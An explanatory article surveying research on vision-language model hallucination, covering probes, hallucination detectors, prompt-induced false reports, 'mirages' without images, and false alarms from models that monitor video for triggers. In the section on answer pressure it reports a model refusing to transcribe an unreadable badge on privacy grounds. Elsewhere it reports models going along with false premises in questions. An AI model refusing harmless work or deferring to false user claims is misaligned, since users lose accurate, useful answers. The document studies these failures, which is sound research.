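In *Encoded but Unused*, Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026) asked models about the colour, material and shape of objects in 6,074 ordinary photographs. They trained a probe to check whether a model's internal activations contained both the object and its correct attribute. The probe found both for 84.4% of LLaVA-1.6-7B's wrong answers and 70.0% of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's.

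A probe makes mistakes too, so Veikherman and colleagues calculated a lower bound. Among the model's wrong answers,

share with unused evidence ≥ 1 − P(probe finds nothing) / P(probe finds nothing after noise covers the object)

The correction assumes that the probe finds nothing at least as often when the evidence is missing as when noise merely obscures the object. The noisy images therefore give a cautious estimate of how often the probe recognises missing evidence. Applying the correction lowers the figures to 77.5% and 61.0%. The bound depends on that assumption, but even at the lower figures, unused evidence is the more common cause of error in this test.

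They then increased the attention that the model's text tokens paid to the part of the image containing the object. (Attention determines how much each token draws on the others.) This corrected 25.2% of the wrong answers where the probe had found the evidence, and 12% of those where it had not. The difference suggests that the probe detects something relevant. But about three quarters of the answers where it had found the evidence stayed wrong, so failure to attend to the right place is not the only cause of these errors.

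*The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) damaged the part of the image that mattered to the question. The answer stayed the same in 40% to 97% of samples, depending on the model and the test, even when a probe on the vision encoder could detect the change. Some unchanged answers may be reasonable, since a blurred bus is often still recognisable as a bus. High-confidence answers that barely respond to the image are more worrying, and they were associated with hallucination.

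None of these experiments quite fits a hallucinated trigger, such as a knife that isn't in the image. Veikherman and colleagues could point to a traffic light and check whether the model had registered that it was red. An absent knife has no location to point to, so a model has to search the whole image to establish that there isn't one.

### An absent lamp under the Jacobian lens

In a small experiment published as a blog post, LLaVA-1.5-7B answered questions such as "Is there a lamp in this image?" about 39 images covering 13 categories of object. It said "yes" for all 39 absent objects and all 39 present ones, so its answers did not indicate whether an object was present.

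The author then looked inside the model with the Jacobian lens, a method from the AI company Anthropic for finding out which words a set of internal activations makes more likely. An older method, the logit lens, takes the activations h at some middle layer and applies the model's final word-scoring step W to them directly, as if the remaining layers did nothing:

logit lens: scores = W h

The Jacobian lens first estimates what the later layers would do. A Jacobian is a table of rates of change. Here it records how much the model's later state moves when one nudges each number at the middle layer. Averaging this table over many inputs gives J, and

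Jacobian lens: scores = W J h

The author applied this to the parts of the model that hold the image and ranked all 32,000 vocabulary items by score. A rank near 1 means a strong signal.

| Object | Median rank of its name |
|---|---|
| In the image | 16 |
| Absent, but named in the question | 111 |
| Absent and not named | 430 |

The paper describes the signal for absent objects named in the question as about ten times weaker than the signal for visible ones. The ranks differ by a factor of about seven, and rank is only a rough guide to strength, but the separation is clear. It also appeared with the plain logit lens, so the new method did not create it.

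The model's lean towards "yes" over "no", measured at each layer, began to rise around layer 13 and peaked around layer 20. It followed almost the same curve for present and absent objects. The model's activations distinguished a visible dog from an absent lamp, but its answer about the lamp did not reflect that difference.

When the question was instead "Which of these is in the image: a lamp or a dog?", the model chose correctly 38 times out of 39 with the options in one order and 37 out of 39 in the other. This is better evidence than the lens results that the model had usable information, because it comes from the model's own behaviour. However, it does not show that the model could have answered the original question. The model can choose between a lamp and a dog just by comparing how strongly each is present, but to say "no" to a lamp it needs a threshold for how strong the signal has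 to be.

This result may not generalise far, because the sample is tiny and the model is old. LLaVA-1.5 also said "no" for most of the absent objects on POPE, so its answering "yes" every time here must be partly due to the set-up. Unusually, the question came before the image, so the model could process the image with the word "lamp" already in its context. This may be why naming an absent object moved that object from rank 430 to rank 111. In *Encoded but Unused*, the image came first, so the probes could not pick up the question in this way.

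The lamp example also shows that the type of error can depend on how the investigator measures the model's judgement. The model judged the lamp present when asked a yes/no question, so an alarm set off by the lamp would count as a perception error, with a hallucinated trigger. It judged the lamp absent when asked to choose between the lamp and the dog, so the same alarm would count as a policy error.

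### Detecting hallucinations from internal signals

If a model's internal activations often distinguish objects in the image from absent ones, a detector could in principle use them to check a reported trigger. Many detectors rely on attention, on the theory that a model attends less to the image when it hallucinates.

Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues (2026), in *HaloProbe*, found a flaw in that theory. Real objects do receive more attention on average. But attention to the image falls as a caption gets longer, and hallucinated objects tend to come later. When the researchers compared words at the same position, hallucinated objects usually received as much attention as real ones, or more. Some invented numbers show how this can happen:

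| | Early words | Late words | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real objects | 0.50 (80% of mentions) | 0.20 (20% of mentions) | 0.44 |
| Hallucinated objects | 0.55 (20% of mentions) | 0.25 (80% of mentions) | 0.31 |

Hallucinated objects get more attention than real ones in both columns but less on average, because most of them appear late in the caption, where attention is lower. This reversal is called Simpson's paradox. A detector that relies on average attention may in effect be measuring how far into the caption a word appears.

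HaloProbe deals with this by separating the evidence inside the model from simple facts about the caption:

1. A VLM describes an image, and CHAIR labels each object it mentions as real or hallucinated. These labels serve as training data.
2. For each object word, HaloProbe records how strongly the model attends to the 20 image patches it attends to most, and how evenly it spreads its attention among them. It does this for every attention unit in every layer, both at that word and at the next one. It also records how confident the model was in its choice of word.
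3. A small neural network estimates f, the probability that the object is real. It sees the word's position and how often the object has come up, as well as the internal signals. However, Zohrabi and colleagues balance its training data so that real and hallucinated objects are equally common at each position and repetition count. Position alone then can't give the answer away, and the network has to use the internal signals.
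4. A second, simpler network estimates g, the probability that the object is real given only its position and repetition count. It learns from the natural mix of words, in which most objects are real.
5. HaloProbe combines the two estimates using Bayes' rule:

P(real) = f g / (f g + (1 − f)(1 − g))

Suppose the internal signals look suspicious, with f = 0.3. If the object comes early in the caption and g = 0.9, the result is 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.07) = 0.79, so HaloProbe accepts the object. If it comes late and g = 0.6, the result is 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.28) = 0.39, so HaloProbe flags it.

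On LLaVA-1.5-7B, HaloProbe correctly classified 90.0% of object words as real or hallucinated, but calling every object real would have been right about 84% of the time. The published precision of 92.5% and recall of 95.8% measure how well it identified real objects. Together with the accuracy, they imply that HaloProbe caught only about 60% of the hallucinated objects, and that about a quarter of the objects it flagged as hallucinated were real.

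HaloProbe can still greatly reduce hallucinations in captions. Zohrabi and colleagues used it to mark suspect objects for removal by another language model, or to choose between alternative captions. On average across three ways of generating captions, this reduced the share of LLaVA-1.5's captions with a hallucinated object from about 52% to 19.4%. The figure rose to 36.1% when they removed the information about position and repetition, but only to 22.0% when they instead removed the detailed attention measurements. Much of HaloProbe's practical benefit therefore comes from facts about the caption that are available without examining the model's internals.

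The hidden-state detector in TruthPrInt, which examines the model's internal activations just before an object word, has a different balance of errors. When its threshold is set to wrongly flag 1% of real objects, it catches about 20% of hallucinated ones. If one object in ten is hallucinated, as Duan and colleagues found for MiniGPT-4, then 1,000 object words would include 100 hallucinations. The detector would flag 20 of these, along with 9 of the 900 real objects. A flag is therefore fairly good evidence of a hallucination, but the absence of a flag is very weak evidence that an object is real. The detector also worked poorly on new models and data until the researchers added a step to align the internal activations.

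### When conditions change

Chen and colleagues compared seven such detectors on 5,000 COCO images and six VLMs. Two used only the probabilities of the model's output words, and five used its internal signals. The comparison did not include HaloProbe or other detectors that need a trained classifier.

One of the seven was the Prelim Attention Score, which researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory introduced in *PAS* (2025). It adds up the attention from an object word to the words the model has already written. A high score is supposed to mean that the model relied on its own text. The laboratory's announcement of the method, *Seeing or guessing?* (2026), presented it as a way to detect whether output is "grounded in the image". A similar method, SVAR, adds up the attention from the object word to the image. A third, Internal Confidence, uses the logit lens to check whether any part of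 the image supports the word.

Chen and colleagues compare these with a rule that uses neither the image nor the model. It treats an object as more likely to be a hallucination the later it appears in the caption. The figures below are the percentage of the time that each method scores a randomly chosen hallucinated object higher than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing would give 50%.

| | LLaVA-1.5-13B | Qwen3-VL-8B | Average of six models |
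|---|---|---|---|
| Position in caption | 83.2 | 73.9 | 79.7 |
| PAS | 83.4 | 77.1 | 81.2 |
| SVAR | 81.4 | 79.3 | 81.3 |
| Internal Confidence | 74.8 | 69.1 | 76.2 |

Position alone does almost as well as the best internal methods, although it lags further behind on Qwen3-VL. To test whether the methods were measuring position, Chen and colleagues deleted the sentences before an object and measured how far its score fell. They then replaced those sentences with uninformative filler, which removes their meaning but keeps the object roughly where it was. For LLaVA-1.5-13B, position accounted for about 93% of the fall in SVAR's score and 98% of the fall in PAS's.

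In one of two further tests on the same model, Chen and colleagues gave the detectors a blank grey image but kept the original caption. A detector that checks words against the image should fail completely. Internal Confidence and the two methods based on output probabilities did fall to chance or below, but SVAR and PAS hardly changed. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that PAS measures grounding in the image, at least for this model. On other VLMs, some methods were sensitive to both position and the image.

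In the other test, the model was asked to describe small objects first. Hallucinations then appeared earlier, and SVAR and PAS fell to near chance. Internal Confidence, which had scored well below both in the standard test, now scored higher than either.

Internal signals are still useful. Combining all seven methods with position scored 89 on LLaVA-1.5-13B, against 83 for position alone. These results also may not fully apply to HaloProbe, which treats position separately. If the order of a caption changed, HaloProbe's estimate g would be wrong, but one could retrain g on the new kind of caption. It is not known whether f would still work.

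Researchers developed these detectors under conditions very different from those of a model watching for a trigger. In *BEAT*, the model falsely reports a knife at the start of its answer. A detector that relies on position would rate that word among the least likely to be hallucinated.

### From what a probe can decode to what a model uses

Even if a better probe could reliably read "knife" or "no knife" from a model's internal activations during a false alarm, that would not show why the false alarm occurred. As Zhou acknowledged, a probe can find information that the model never uses. It can also succeed by detecting something that often appears with the object, such as a chopping board. Veikherman and colleagues make a similar point about their own probe, and add that a negative result may only mean that the probe missed something.

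*Mirage Probes* found a recoverable signature inside the model when it described images that nobody had supplied. This signature can identify a suspicious answer, but it is not necessarily what caused the model to give that answer.

Finding out what a model uses requires changing its internal activations and checking whether the output changes. A related experiment did this for image descriptions. Exchanging the internal directions for "dog" and "cat" made the model describe a Dalmatian on a grassy field as a cat with black and white spots, while exchanging two unrelated words at the same strength had no effect. So the model does use these directions when it describes an image. The experiment did not test whether they also influence its answers to yes/no questions, but the almost identical curves suggest that they have little influence there.

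The same approach could work for a false knife alarm. An experimenter would weaken the model's internal representation of a knife while leaving everything else as intact as possible. If this stopped the alarm, and weakening the representation of an unrelated object by the same amount did not, that would be good evidence that a hallucinated knife had caused the alarm. If the alarm continued, the model may have raised it without representing a knife, although it might also represent knives in a way that the edit missed. None of the experiments described here tried this on a model with a trigger. The test also requires access to the model's internal activations, which users of most commercial models do not have.

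## How wording and missing images lead a model to see things

A prompt can also cause a model to report something absent. A question may refer to an absent object as if it were there, ask for a detail that the image does not contain, or come with a false description of the scene. In the extreme case there is no image, and the model's description comes entirely from the text and its training. A prompt that sets a rule for conditional behaviour has to name the trigger, which may itself lead the model to report it.

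### Questions that assume the object is there

Unlike asking whether a photograph contains a baseball cap, asking which logo is on the cap assumes that the cap is there. Khayatan, Parekh and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of this difference in *When Prompts Override Vision* with HalluScope, a test that asks four questions about each image. In one example, a baseball scene contains a bat but no statue, which would be unrelated to the scene, and no cap, which usually appears with the visible objects. Three questions ask whether the image contains the bat, the statue and the cap, and the fourth asks what logo appears on the batter's cap.

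The table gives each model's percentage of wrong answers about absent objects, on 3,000 images whose objects were identified from COCO's labels. In the last column, an answer is wrong if it treats the absent object as present.

| | Unrelated object, named | Expected object, named | Expected object, assumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 2.8 | 18.5 | 35.2 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 2.1 | 13.2 | 40.7 |
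| InternVL3.5-8B | 5.9 | 35.1 | 58.4 |
| Molmo-7B-D | 14.4 | 38.8 | 70.9 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 8.9 | 45.4 | 93.7 |

Naming an unrelated object caused few errors. Naming an expected object caused more, as on POPE, and assuming the object was there caused still more for every model. That last comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the assumption, because a yes/no question offers "no" as an answer, while a model can only get the logo question right by objecting to it. Some of the difference may come from a trained tendency to go along with the user.

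*PVFH-Bench*, which supplied the example of a model treating a newspaper as a magazine, also tests the effect of a visible object that resembles the absent one. The researchers took 258 COCO photographs and had a VLM pick one clearly visible object and one absent object that is easily confused with it for each. They then asked four questions about each photograph. The averages below cover ten models, five of which answered both with and without written reasoning.

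| Question | For example | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Is the visible object there? | Is there a newspaper? | 97.4% |
| Is the lookalike there? | Is there a magazine? | 77.8% |
| Where is an unrelated absent object? | Is the television in the upper or lower half? | 72.8% |
| Where is the lookalike? | Is the magazine in the upper or lower half? | 43.5% |

The resemblance and the assumption together lower accuracy by more than the sum of their separate effects. When the image contained something similar to the object, a question that assumed the object was present lowered accuracy by 34.3 points. For unrelated objects, the drop was at most 27.2 points, because accuracy on the plain question about them, which PVFH-Bench leaves out, can't exceed 100%.

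Models did worse on the last question when they wrote out their reasoning. The five models that answered both ways averaged 60.9% without reasoning and 40.2% with it. In more than two thirds of the reasoning models' errors, the same model had correctly said the object was absent when asked plainly. So these models could often tell a newspaper from a magazine, but still reasoned as if a magazine were there when the question assumed one.

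Some of these errors are not hallucinations. In one case, Qwen3.5-Plus was asked whether a licence plate was to the left or right of a street sign. It wrote in its reasoning that the image contained no licence plate but that it had to answer anyway. It then considered which other sign the user might have mistaken for a plate, and answered that the plate was on the right. Had that answer been an alarm, it would have been a policy error, because the model had judged the object absent. But when another language model sorted the reasoning behind such failures, it most often found the pattern from the magazine case, where the model used a real object as evidence for the absent one.

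Mixed answers are also hard to score. Seed-2.0-Lite often denied that the object was there and then gave a position for it or for something similar. Its accuracy on the last question was 68.6% when scored by one language-model judge and 54.3% when scored by a stricter judge. A monitoring system would have the same problem if a model wrote that it saw no weapon and then filled in the weapon's location.

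A prompt can also be wrong about something that is in the image. *Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested each model only on images whose objects it had already counted correctly, then asked it to describe more objects than the image contained, such as four waterlilies in a picture of three. With two to four objects in the image, the three models repeated the false number in roughly 20% to 40% of cases. With more than four, the rate approached 80% to 90%, and in one extreme example a model described fifty-nine cats in a picture of nine. The models were less sure of the true count in the more crowded pictures, which fits the idea that text has more influence where the visual evidence is weak.

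The same study identified some of the attention heads responsible. Attention heads are small units in each layer that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. Disabling between three and ten heads in each model reduced the share of answers that repeated the false number from 43–64% to 1–10%. Disabling the same number of random heads in the same layers had little effect. Two of the models use the same language model with different vision encoders, and five of their ten most influential heads were the same, including the top two. This suggests that the copying happens mainly in the language model.

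The more detailed a question is, the more details it can get wrong. According to MCML's *When Vision AI Hallucinates Details* (2026), a summary of research at a machine-learning centre in Munich, models become less accurate as questions combine more objects, attributes and relations. A rule about a worker without a helmet inside a barrier, for example, combines all three. Training on questions with small false details made models better at rejecting them without harming their general visual skills.

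### Pressure to give an answer

A prompt can also insist on an answer without making any false claim about what is visible. Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Tone Matters*, tried this with Ghost-100, a set of 600 generated images in which the important detail is missing or illegible. One type of image shows a name badge with unreadable text, and another shows a clock or watch that nobody could read. Any specific name or time in the answer is therefore an invention. Each image comes with five prompts of increasing force. For the badge, they are:

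1. "Is the name clearly visible in this image? Answer Yes or No."
2. "Please attempt to transcribe the name printed on the badge."
3. "Accurately transcribe the name printed on the badge shown in the image."
4. A statement that the model is "required to provide" the transcription.
5. An order to provide the name immediately, "without refusal, explanation, or deviation".

Three small open models invented details much more often at level 2 than at level 1, but more forceful wording after that did not reliably increase the rate. It fell between levels 2 and 3 for Qwen3-VL-8B, between levels 3 and 4 for Qwen2-VL-7B, and at level 5 for MiniCPM-V 2.6. Individual answers were just as uneven. For one watch, the answer was "No" at level 1 and 3:13 at every later level.

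The jump from level 1 to level 2 is the clearest result, but both the tone and the type of question change there. Level 1 is a question about whether the name is legible, while the other levels are requests for the name itself, which assume that there is one to read. The jump may therefore be another effect of a false assumption. Levels 2 to 5 allow a fairer comparison of tone, and the pattern across them is irregular.

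Hong and colleagues think the harshest prompts set off refusals that models learned in safety training. If so, the lower rates don't mean the models got better at noticing what was missing. At level 5, one model declined to give the name on the badge because this might "compromise privacy and security", which implies there was a name to protect. The scoring rules count a refusal like this as a correct answer. In the published examples, the level 5 prompt for clocks also asks for the "name" on the clock, so it is not just a more forceful version of the others.

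### False text beside the image and inside it

A prompt may contain text about the scene, such as a caption, a report from another system or the robot's own earlier observations. In *Do Multimodal LLMs See Before They Read?*, Lai and Huang (2026) tested what happens when such text is false. Their main test used 499 generated pictures that defy common sense. For each picture, Gemini 3 Flash wrote a question whose common-sense answer was wrong for that picture, and a sentence supporting that answer.

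| | Accuracy, image only | Accuracy with false sentence | Answers that followed the false sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 26.3% | 7.9% | 92.0% |
| Qwen3-Thinking | 35.7% | 41.7% | 54.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8.6% | 52.3% | 54.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 56.3% | 66.7% | 29.3% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 36.1% | 49.3% | 23.0% |
| Qwen3-Instruct | 56.2% | 77.8% | 14.2% |

GPT-5.1 did worse when the prompt included a false description of the image, but the other five models did better. One possible reason is that even a false description can indicate which part of the image matters. The comparison is also uneven because only the prompt with the description told the models to give priority to the image.

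The wording of the sentence also made a large difference. Two vaguer, more hedged versions raised GPT-5.1's accuracy to 39.1% and 48.3%. When GPT-4o wrote new false sentences for 100 of the pictures, GPT-5.1 scored 68.0%. The 92.0% describes one model's response to one style of false text, so it isn't a general rate.

Lai and Huang also varied when the model received the false sentence. GPT-5.1 first described the picture, and a second call then answered the question using that description and the false sentence. Accuracy was 63.7% when the first call included the sentence and 84.2% when it did not. At least for this model, the sentence seems to have changed the description as well as how the model weighed the evidence afterwards. Withholding the sentence from the first call helped four of the other models less, and Kimi-K2.5 did worse.

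Text does not always override what a model would otherwise expect. In *MissingBench-Verified* (2026), models kept reporting an essential part of an object after the researchers had removed it from the picture, even when given text from a simulated perfect detector stating that the part was gone. That text was true but went against common sense, unlike Lai and Huang's false sentences, which agreed with it. A plausible explanation for both results is that text influences a model most when it matches what the model would have predicted anyway. If so, a false report of a trigger such as a knife would be more likely to mislead a model when the picture shows a kitchen than when it shows a swimming pool.

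Misleading text can also be part of the image. Qi, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *When Text Hijacks Vision*, drew captions on every frame of short videos and asked multiple-choice questions about what happened. One video shows a person securing wooden beams, with a caption about a person cutting metal. Each false caption matched one of the three wrong options, and random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

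On videos from one source, Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 72.8% of these questions correctly, Qwen3-VL-235B 50.2% and Qwen3-VL-30B 27.6%. On a source that tests finer details of timing, the scores were 61.9%, 26.7% and 15.7%, respectively. Qwen3-VL-30B's 15.7% is well below 25%, which is hard to explain unless the captions drew the model towards the wrong option. Larger models were misled less often.

Security cameras often record writing on posters, packaging and clothes. The results from Qi and colleagues make it worth checking whether the word "knife" on a shop sign makes a model report a knife, though they did not test this. If a written word can do this, anyone could set off the alarm on purpose by holding up a sign.

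### Mirages

In a mirage, the model describes an image that nobody supplied. *Mirage*, a 2026 paper from Stanford University by Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, measured how often this happens with Phantom-0, a set of 200 questions about images in 20 categories, from medical scans to licence plates. The researchers sent the questions without any images or further instructions. GPT-5 then checked the answers, and any answer that neither mentioned the missing image nor expressed uncertainty counted as a mirage.

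Every current model tested, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, gave such answers more than 60% of the time on average across the categories. Many answers were very specific. Gemini 3 Pro gave the number of a Texas licence plate and reported ninety-eight people in a crowd. Asked what tissue a microscope slide showed, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle.

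Small additions to the prompt raised the rates further. When the prompt included an instruction, common in evaluations, to base all statements on the visual evidence, most models produced mirages 90% to 100% of the time. The companies' chat products normally detected a missing image more often than the same models did through their programming interfaces, but adding the line "Number of attachments: 1" removed most of that advantage. Both additions imply that there is an image, so this looks like another case of a false assumption in the prompt, this time about the whole image instead of one object in it.

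Asadi and colleagues also asked Gemini 3 Pro to describe and diagnose five types of non-existent medical image, 200 times each. "Normal" and no diagnosis at all were among the most common single results, but diseases combined were more common. They included melanoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment. The prompt may have encouraged this because it was worded as a request for a "final diagnosis" of the user's own scan, and people who ask for that are more likely than most to be ill.

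A mirage can contain the right answer, because many test questions reveal their answers. On six standard benchmarks, four leading models kept an average of 70% to 80% of their accuracy after researchers removed the images. A small text-only model, trained on chest X-ray questions without the X-rays, beat radiologists by more than 10% on average on new questions from the same benchmark.

The researchers then gave GPT-5.1 the same questions with a note saying that the image had been removed and that it should guess. Its accuracy fell in most categories. On MMMU-Pro, a test of 30 academic subjects, its accuracy was lower with the note in 23 subjects and higher in 5. Asadi and colleagues infer that when the model proceeds as if there were an image, it works differently and picks up hidden patterns in the questions that it does not use when guessing. They may be right, but the note also told the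 model to rely on its knowledge and to give a reason, and either instruction could have affected its accuracy.

Somewhat newer models have the same problem. *Detect Before You Leap* (Miah, Haque et al., 2026) tested 14 models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4. It paired each question with the right image, a wrong image from the same field, a wrong image from another field, and a black image. The paper reports mirage rates of 57.3% to 75.0% of all inputs, but only three quarters of the inputs lacked the right image. Dividing the rates by 0.75 shows that the models answered between 76% and 100% of the questions they should have declined.

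Training can greatly reduce mirages. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026), training cut the mirage rate on blank and wrong images from 45–88% to 3–18% across ten base models. Mirages on blank images disappeared. The remaining mirages occurred when the image was real and of the right kind, but not the one the question was about. The trained models also declined to answer some questions for which they had the right image.

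### Two possible mechanisms

A model could produce a mirage in at least two ways. According to *Mirage Probes*, it may build a false visual representation internally and then answer as if it were looking at an image. The paper calls this a spurious image. Or it may work out the answer from the question alone, without representing anything visual, which the paper calls a textual bias. Removing give-away questions from training data and benchmarks could reduce textual bias but probably not spurious images.

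To look for these mechanisms, the researchers needed examples of mirages that occur when an image is present. Nobody can observe these directly, so they inferred them by comparing the model's answers with and without the image. If the two answers were the same and similarly worded, they labelled the answer a mirage. If the model said it could not answer when the image was missing, they labelled its answer with the image genuine. They also rephrased each question four times without changing its meaning, which sometimes changed the label. Those cases made good training data for probes because the image and the meaning of the question stayed the same.

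On radiology questions, simple probes using one set of internal activations distinguished the two kinds of answer with 72% to 75% accuracy, against 50% for guessing. A classifier given only the words of the answer reached 59% to 62%. On two other benchmarks, the probes reached only 57% to 68%. The proposed explanation is that radiology mirages are mostly spurious images, while the other benchmarks mix both kinds of mirage, which gives the probes a less consistent signal. In support of this, a language model classified 98% of the questions behind the radiology mirages as needing the image, compared with 58% and 50% on the other two benchmarks.

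However, separating the questions by whether they needed the image did not improve the probes on the other two benchmarks, as it should have if mixing was the problem. The researchers suggest that models and people differ in which questions they can answer from text alone. The labels are also doubtful, since a model that gives the same answer with and without an image might have used the image to confirm its guess. *Mirage Probes* presents the two mechanisms as a hypothesis based on correlations, and the results don't support a much stronger claim.

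### Whether a mirage is a kind of hallucination

Asadi and colleagues argue that a mirage differs in kind from a hallucination. On their account, a model that hallucinates gets details wrong about an input it was given. In a mirage, the model answers as if it had an image when it has none, and the rest of the answer depends on that mistake, which they call a "false epistemic frame". They also point out that a hallucination involves something false, whereas a mirage can lead to an entirely correct answer.

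One can also see a mirage as an ordinary hallucination with less evidence to constrain it. When a badge is too blurred to read, the model fills the gap using the prompt and its training, and it fills a larger gap the same way when there are no visual tokens at all. False assumptions in the prompt make both errors more likely. A correct answer doesn't clearly separate the two either, because a model that reports a refrigerator in every kitchen will usually be right without using the image. *Mirage Probes* proposes that mirages can also happen with an image present. If so, a missing image can't be what defines them.

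The second view seems more likely to be right about the cause, although no experiment here settles it. The first view still captures a practical difference. To notice a missing image, a model only has to register that it received none, but to rule out a knife, it has to search the whole picture. The training results fit this, since training eliminated mirages on blank images but not on wrong images of the right kind. An operator can also deal with missing images without relying on the model, by having a program check that a frame has arrived and is not black, but there is no equally simple check for an absent knife.

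If a model reports a knife when the camera has failed, it has still hallucinated a trigger. But a missing frame can also produce a false all-clear. When a prompt asked GPT-5 for any abnormal findings on a non-existent chest X-ray, it reported none. A monitoring system that did this would miss real triggers for as long as the camera was down, and no one could tell from its answers that the camera had failed.

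### Whether a rule can suggest its own trigger

An operator who tells a model to stop if it sees a knife puts the word "knife" into the prompt for every frame. If mentioning an object can lead a model to report it when it isn't there, the rule itself might cause some of the false alarms.

Some evidence suggests that a question's wording can lead a model to see things that aren't there. In the Jacobian lens experiment, the model's internal signal for an absent object was stronger when the question named that object. Some Phantom-0 answers also seem to be influenced by the question. Gemini 3 Pro reported signs of a recent stroke when asked for them on a non-existent brain scan, and Gemini 2.5 Pro reported signs of diabetic eye disease when asked for those. When the question named no disease, GPT-5 described a clean chest X-ray. However, three answers from three different models are weak evidence.

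Other evidence suggests that naming the trigger has a limited effect. The word "if" leaves open whether there is a knife, so a conditional rule is more like HalluScope's plain questions than its question about the logo. Plain questions that named an absent object led to errors in 2% to 14% of cases when the object was unrelated to the scene, and in 13% to 45% when the scene made it likely. In Zhou's construction scenes, what was in the scene mattered far more than the wording. Qwen's false alarms became much rarer when the picture no longer showed the worker, although the model was still judging the same kind of hazard, while removing the descriptive words from the prompt did not remove the bias.

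The wording probably matters more when a rule is written as if its trigger is present. "Report which door the intruder is using" takes an intruder for granted, like the question about the magazine. A report form with a required field for the type of weapon may have a similar effect, since the model has no easy way to answer that there is none. Asking first whether there is an intruder, and requesting details only if the answer is yes, avoids both problems. This risk applies mainly to rules in prompts, because a model trained to react to a knife, like the household robot in *BEAT*, can have a trigger that the prompt never mentions.

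*Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* comes closest to a direct test, in a side experiment where the prompt told the model to repeat a sentence if the image contained a certain object. The three models did so on 99% to 100% of the images. But every image contained the object, so the experiment measured only the hit rate, not how often the models would repeat the sentence when the object was absent.

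None of these experiments compares a rule that names the trigger with one that doesn't. A researcher could test this by showing a model the same knife-free images with a rule about knives, a rule about something else, and no rule, and counting how often it reports a knife in each case. If it reported knives more often with the knife rule, naming the trigger would be causing some of the false positives.

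## Instructions to act when something appears

An operator can tell a model, "Alert me when someone opens the door," and leave it monitoring a camera feed. This task is harder than answering one question about one picture because the model has to decide at every new frame whether to send an alert, and it nearly always shouldn't. It also has to distinguish a door that is opening from one that was already open, and keep track of whether it has already reported the event.

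A model that checks a scene repeatedly can raise frequent false alarms even if its error rate is low. PaliGemma-3B had a false-alarm rate of 0.7% on the random version of POPE. At one frame per second, that rate would produce more than 25 false reports an hour, probably in clusters because neighbouring frames look alike.

### Four kinds of condition

*TRACE* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight systems on video that arrived one frame per second, so that no system could look ahead. It sorted standing instructions into four kinds by when a response becomes valid.

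| Condition | Instruction | When a response is valid | False alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event onset | "Alert me when someone starts opening the door." | From the first visible moment of opening | Predicting the opening before it begins |
| Event completion | "Tell me after the door is fully closed." | Once the door has closed | Saying it is closed while it is still moving |
| Sufficient evidence | "State the object's color once there is enough evidence." | Once the evidence supports only one answer | Guessing from an unclear outline |
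| State | "Report while someone is standing." | For as long as the person stands | Reporting it before the person stands |

The wording of an instruction determines which alerts are early, because an event such as a door opening has a start and an end. "Alert me when someone opens the door" could refer to the moment the door starts to move or the moment it is open wide enough to walk through. If the operator doesn't specify which, they can't say whether an alert between the two was false.

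These false alarms can have different causes. A model that reports that a door is closed while it is still moving may have got the door's position wrong, which is a perception error, or got it right and responded anyway, which is a policy error. A model that predicts that a door will open may be responding to a hand reaching for the handle. The hand is real evidence, and the prediction may come true, but the condition is not yet met. A correct guess about the colour can still count as a false alarm, because the instruction was to wait for evidence.

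Ma and colleagues give each event a window in which a response counts as timely. For an event at time t, the window is

[t, min(t + 5 seconds, time of the next event))

When the trigger is a state, the window lasts as long as the state does. These windows depend on accurate reference times, which are hard to get. Ma and colleagues took their tasks from two older benchmarks and changed the timing or trigger in 225 of the 415 tasks with standing instructions. Where they could compare old and new times directly, the median shift was 2.2 seconds, and a tenth of the shifts exceeded 20 seconds, which can turn a correct alert into a false alarm.

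### Too early, or about nothing

A model can report that a door is opening two seconds before anyone touches it, or in a corridor that stays empty all night. Both reports may involve a hallucinated trigger, since the door is shut at the time. But an early alert may be harmless or even useful, while a false one sends someone to look for an event that never happens.

TRACE measures only the timing problem. It counts a response as a false alarm if no window is open when the response begins and at least one window is still to come, so every false alarm comes before a real event. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that all their videos contain a trigger, so their results don't show how often a system would report an event that never happens.

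The definition also treats repeated reports inconsistently. Suppose a model reports a door opening, then reports the same opening again ten seconds later. The second report counts as a false alarm only if the door opens again later in the video, although the model has done the same thing either way.

TRACE also uses an unusual denominator for its false-alarm rate. It divides false alarms by the system's total responses rather than by the number of moments when the trigger is absent. A system that responds once, too early, and never again therefore has a false-alarm rate of 100%.

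### How well current systems time their alerts

The table shows six of the eight systems. The first column is the average score for the content of timely responses, with missed windows counted as zero.

| | Average score | Responses that were false alarms | Windows missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| JoyAI | 17.1% | 50.5% | 32.1% |
| LiveCC | 13.0% | 65.0% | 0.3% |
| MOSS-VL | 8.1% | 41.1% | 47.2% |
| AURA | 7.9% | 59.1% | 47.6% |
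| MOSS-Preview | 4.5% | 77.7% | 35.7% |
| VideoLLM-Online | 0.2% | 82.4% | 60.4% |

LiveCC responded in all but 4 of the 1,270 windows, but most of its responses came when it should have been silent, and its timely ones were usually wrong. A system that talks all the time will respond in almost every window by chance, so a high response rate alone doesn't show good detection. MOSS-VL and AURA have nearly the same average score, but false alarms made up a much larger share of AURA's responses than of MOSS-VL's.

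The low scores may understate what some systems detected. On the more open-ended tasks, a language model graded the responses without seeing the video. It disagreed with a human grader on 6 of 36 responses, all of which the human accepted. JoyAI's lead is also hard to interpret. Ma and colleagues tested it as a complete product with its own memory and scheduling, but tested the others as models with a thin layer of software around them.

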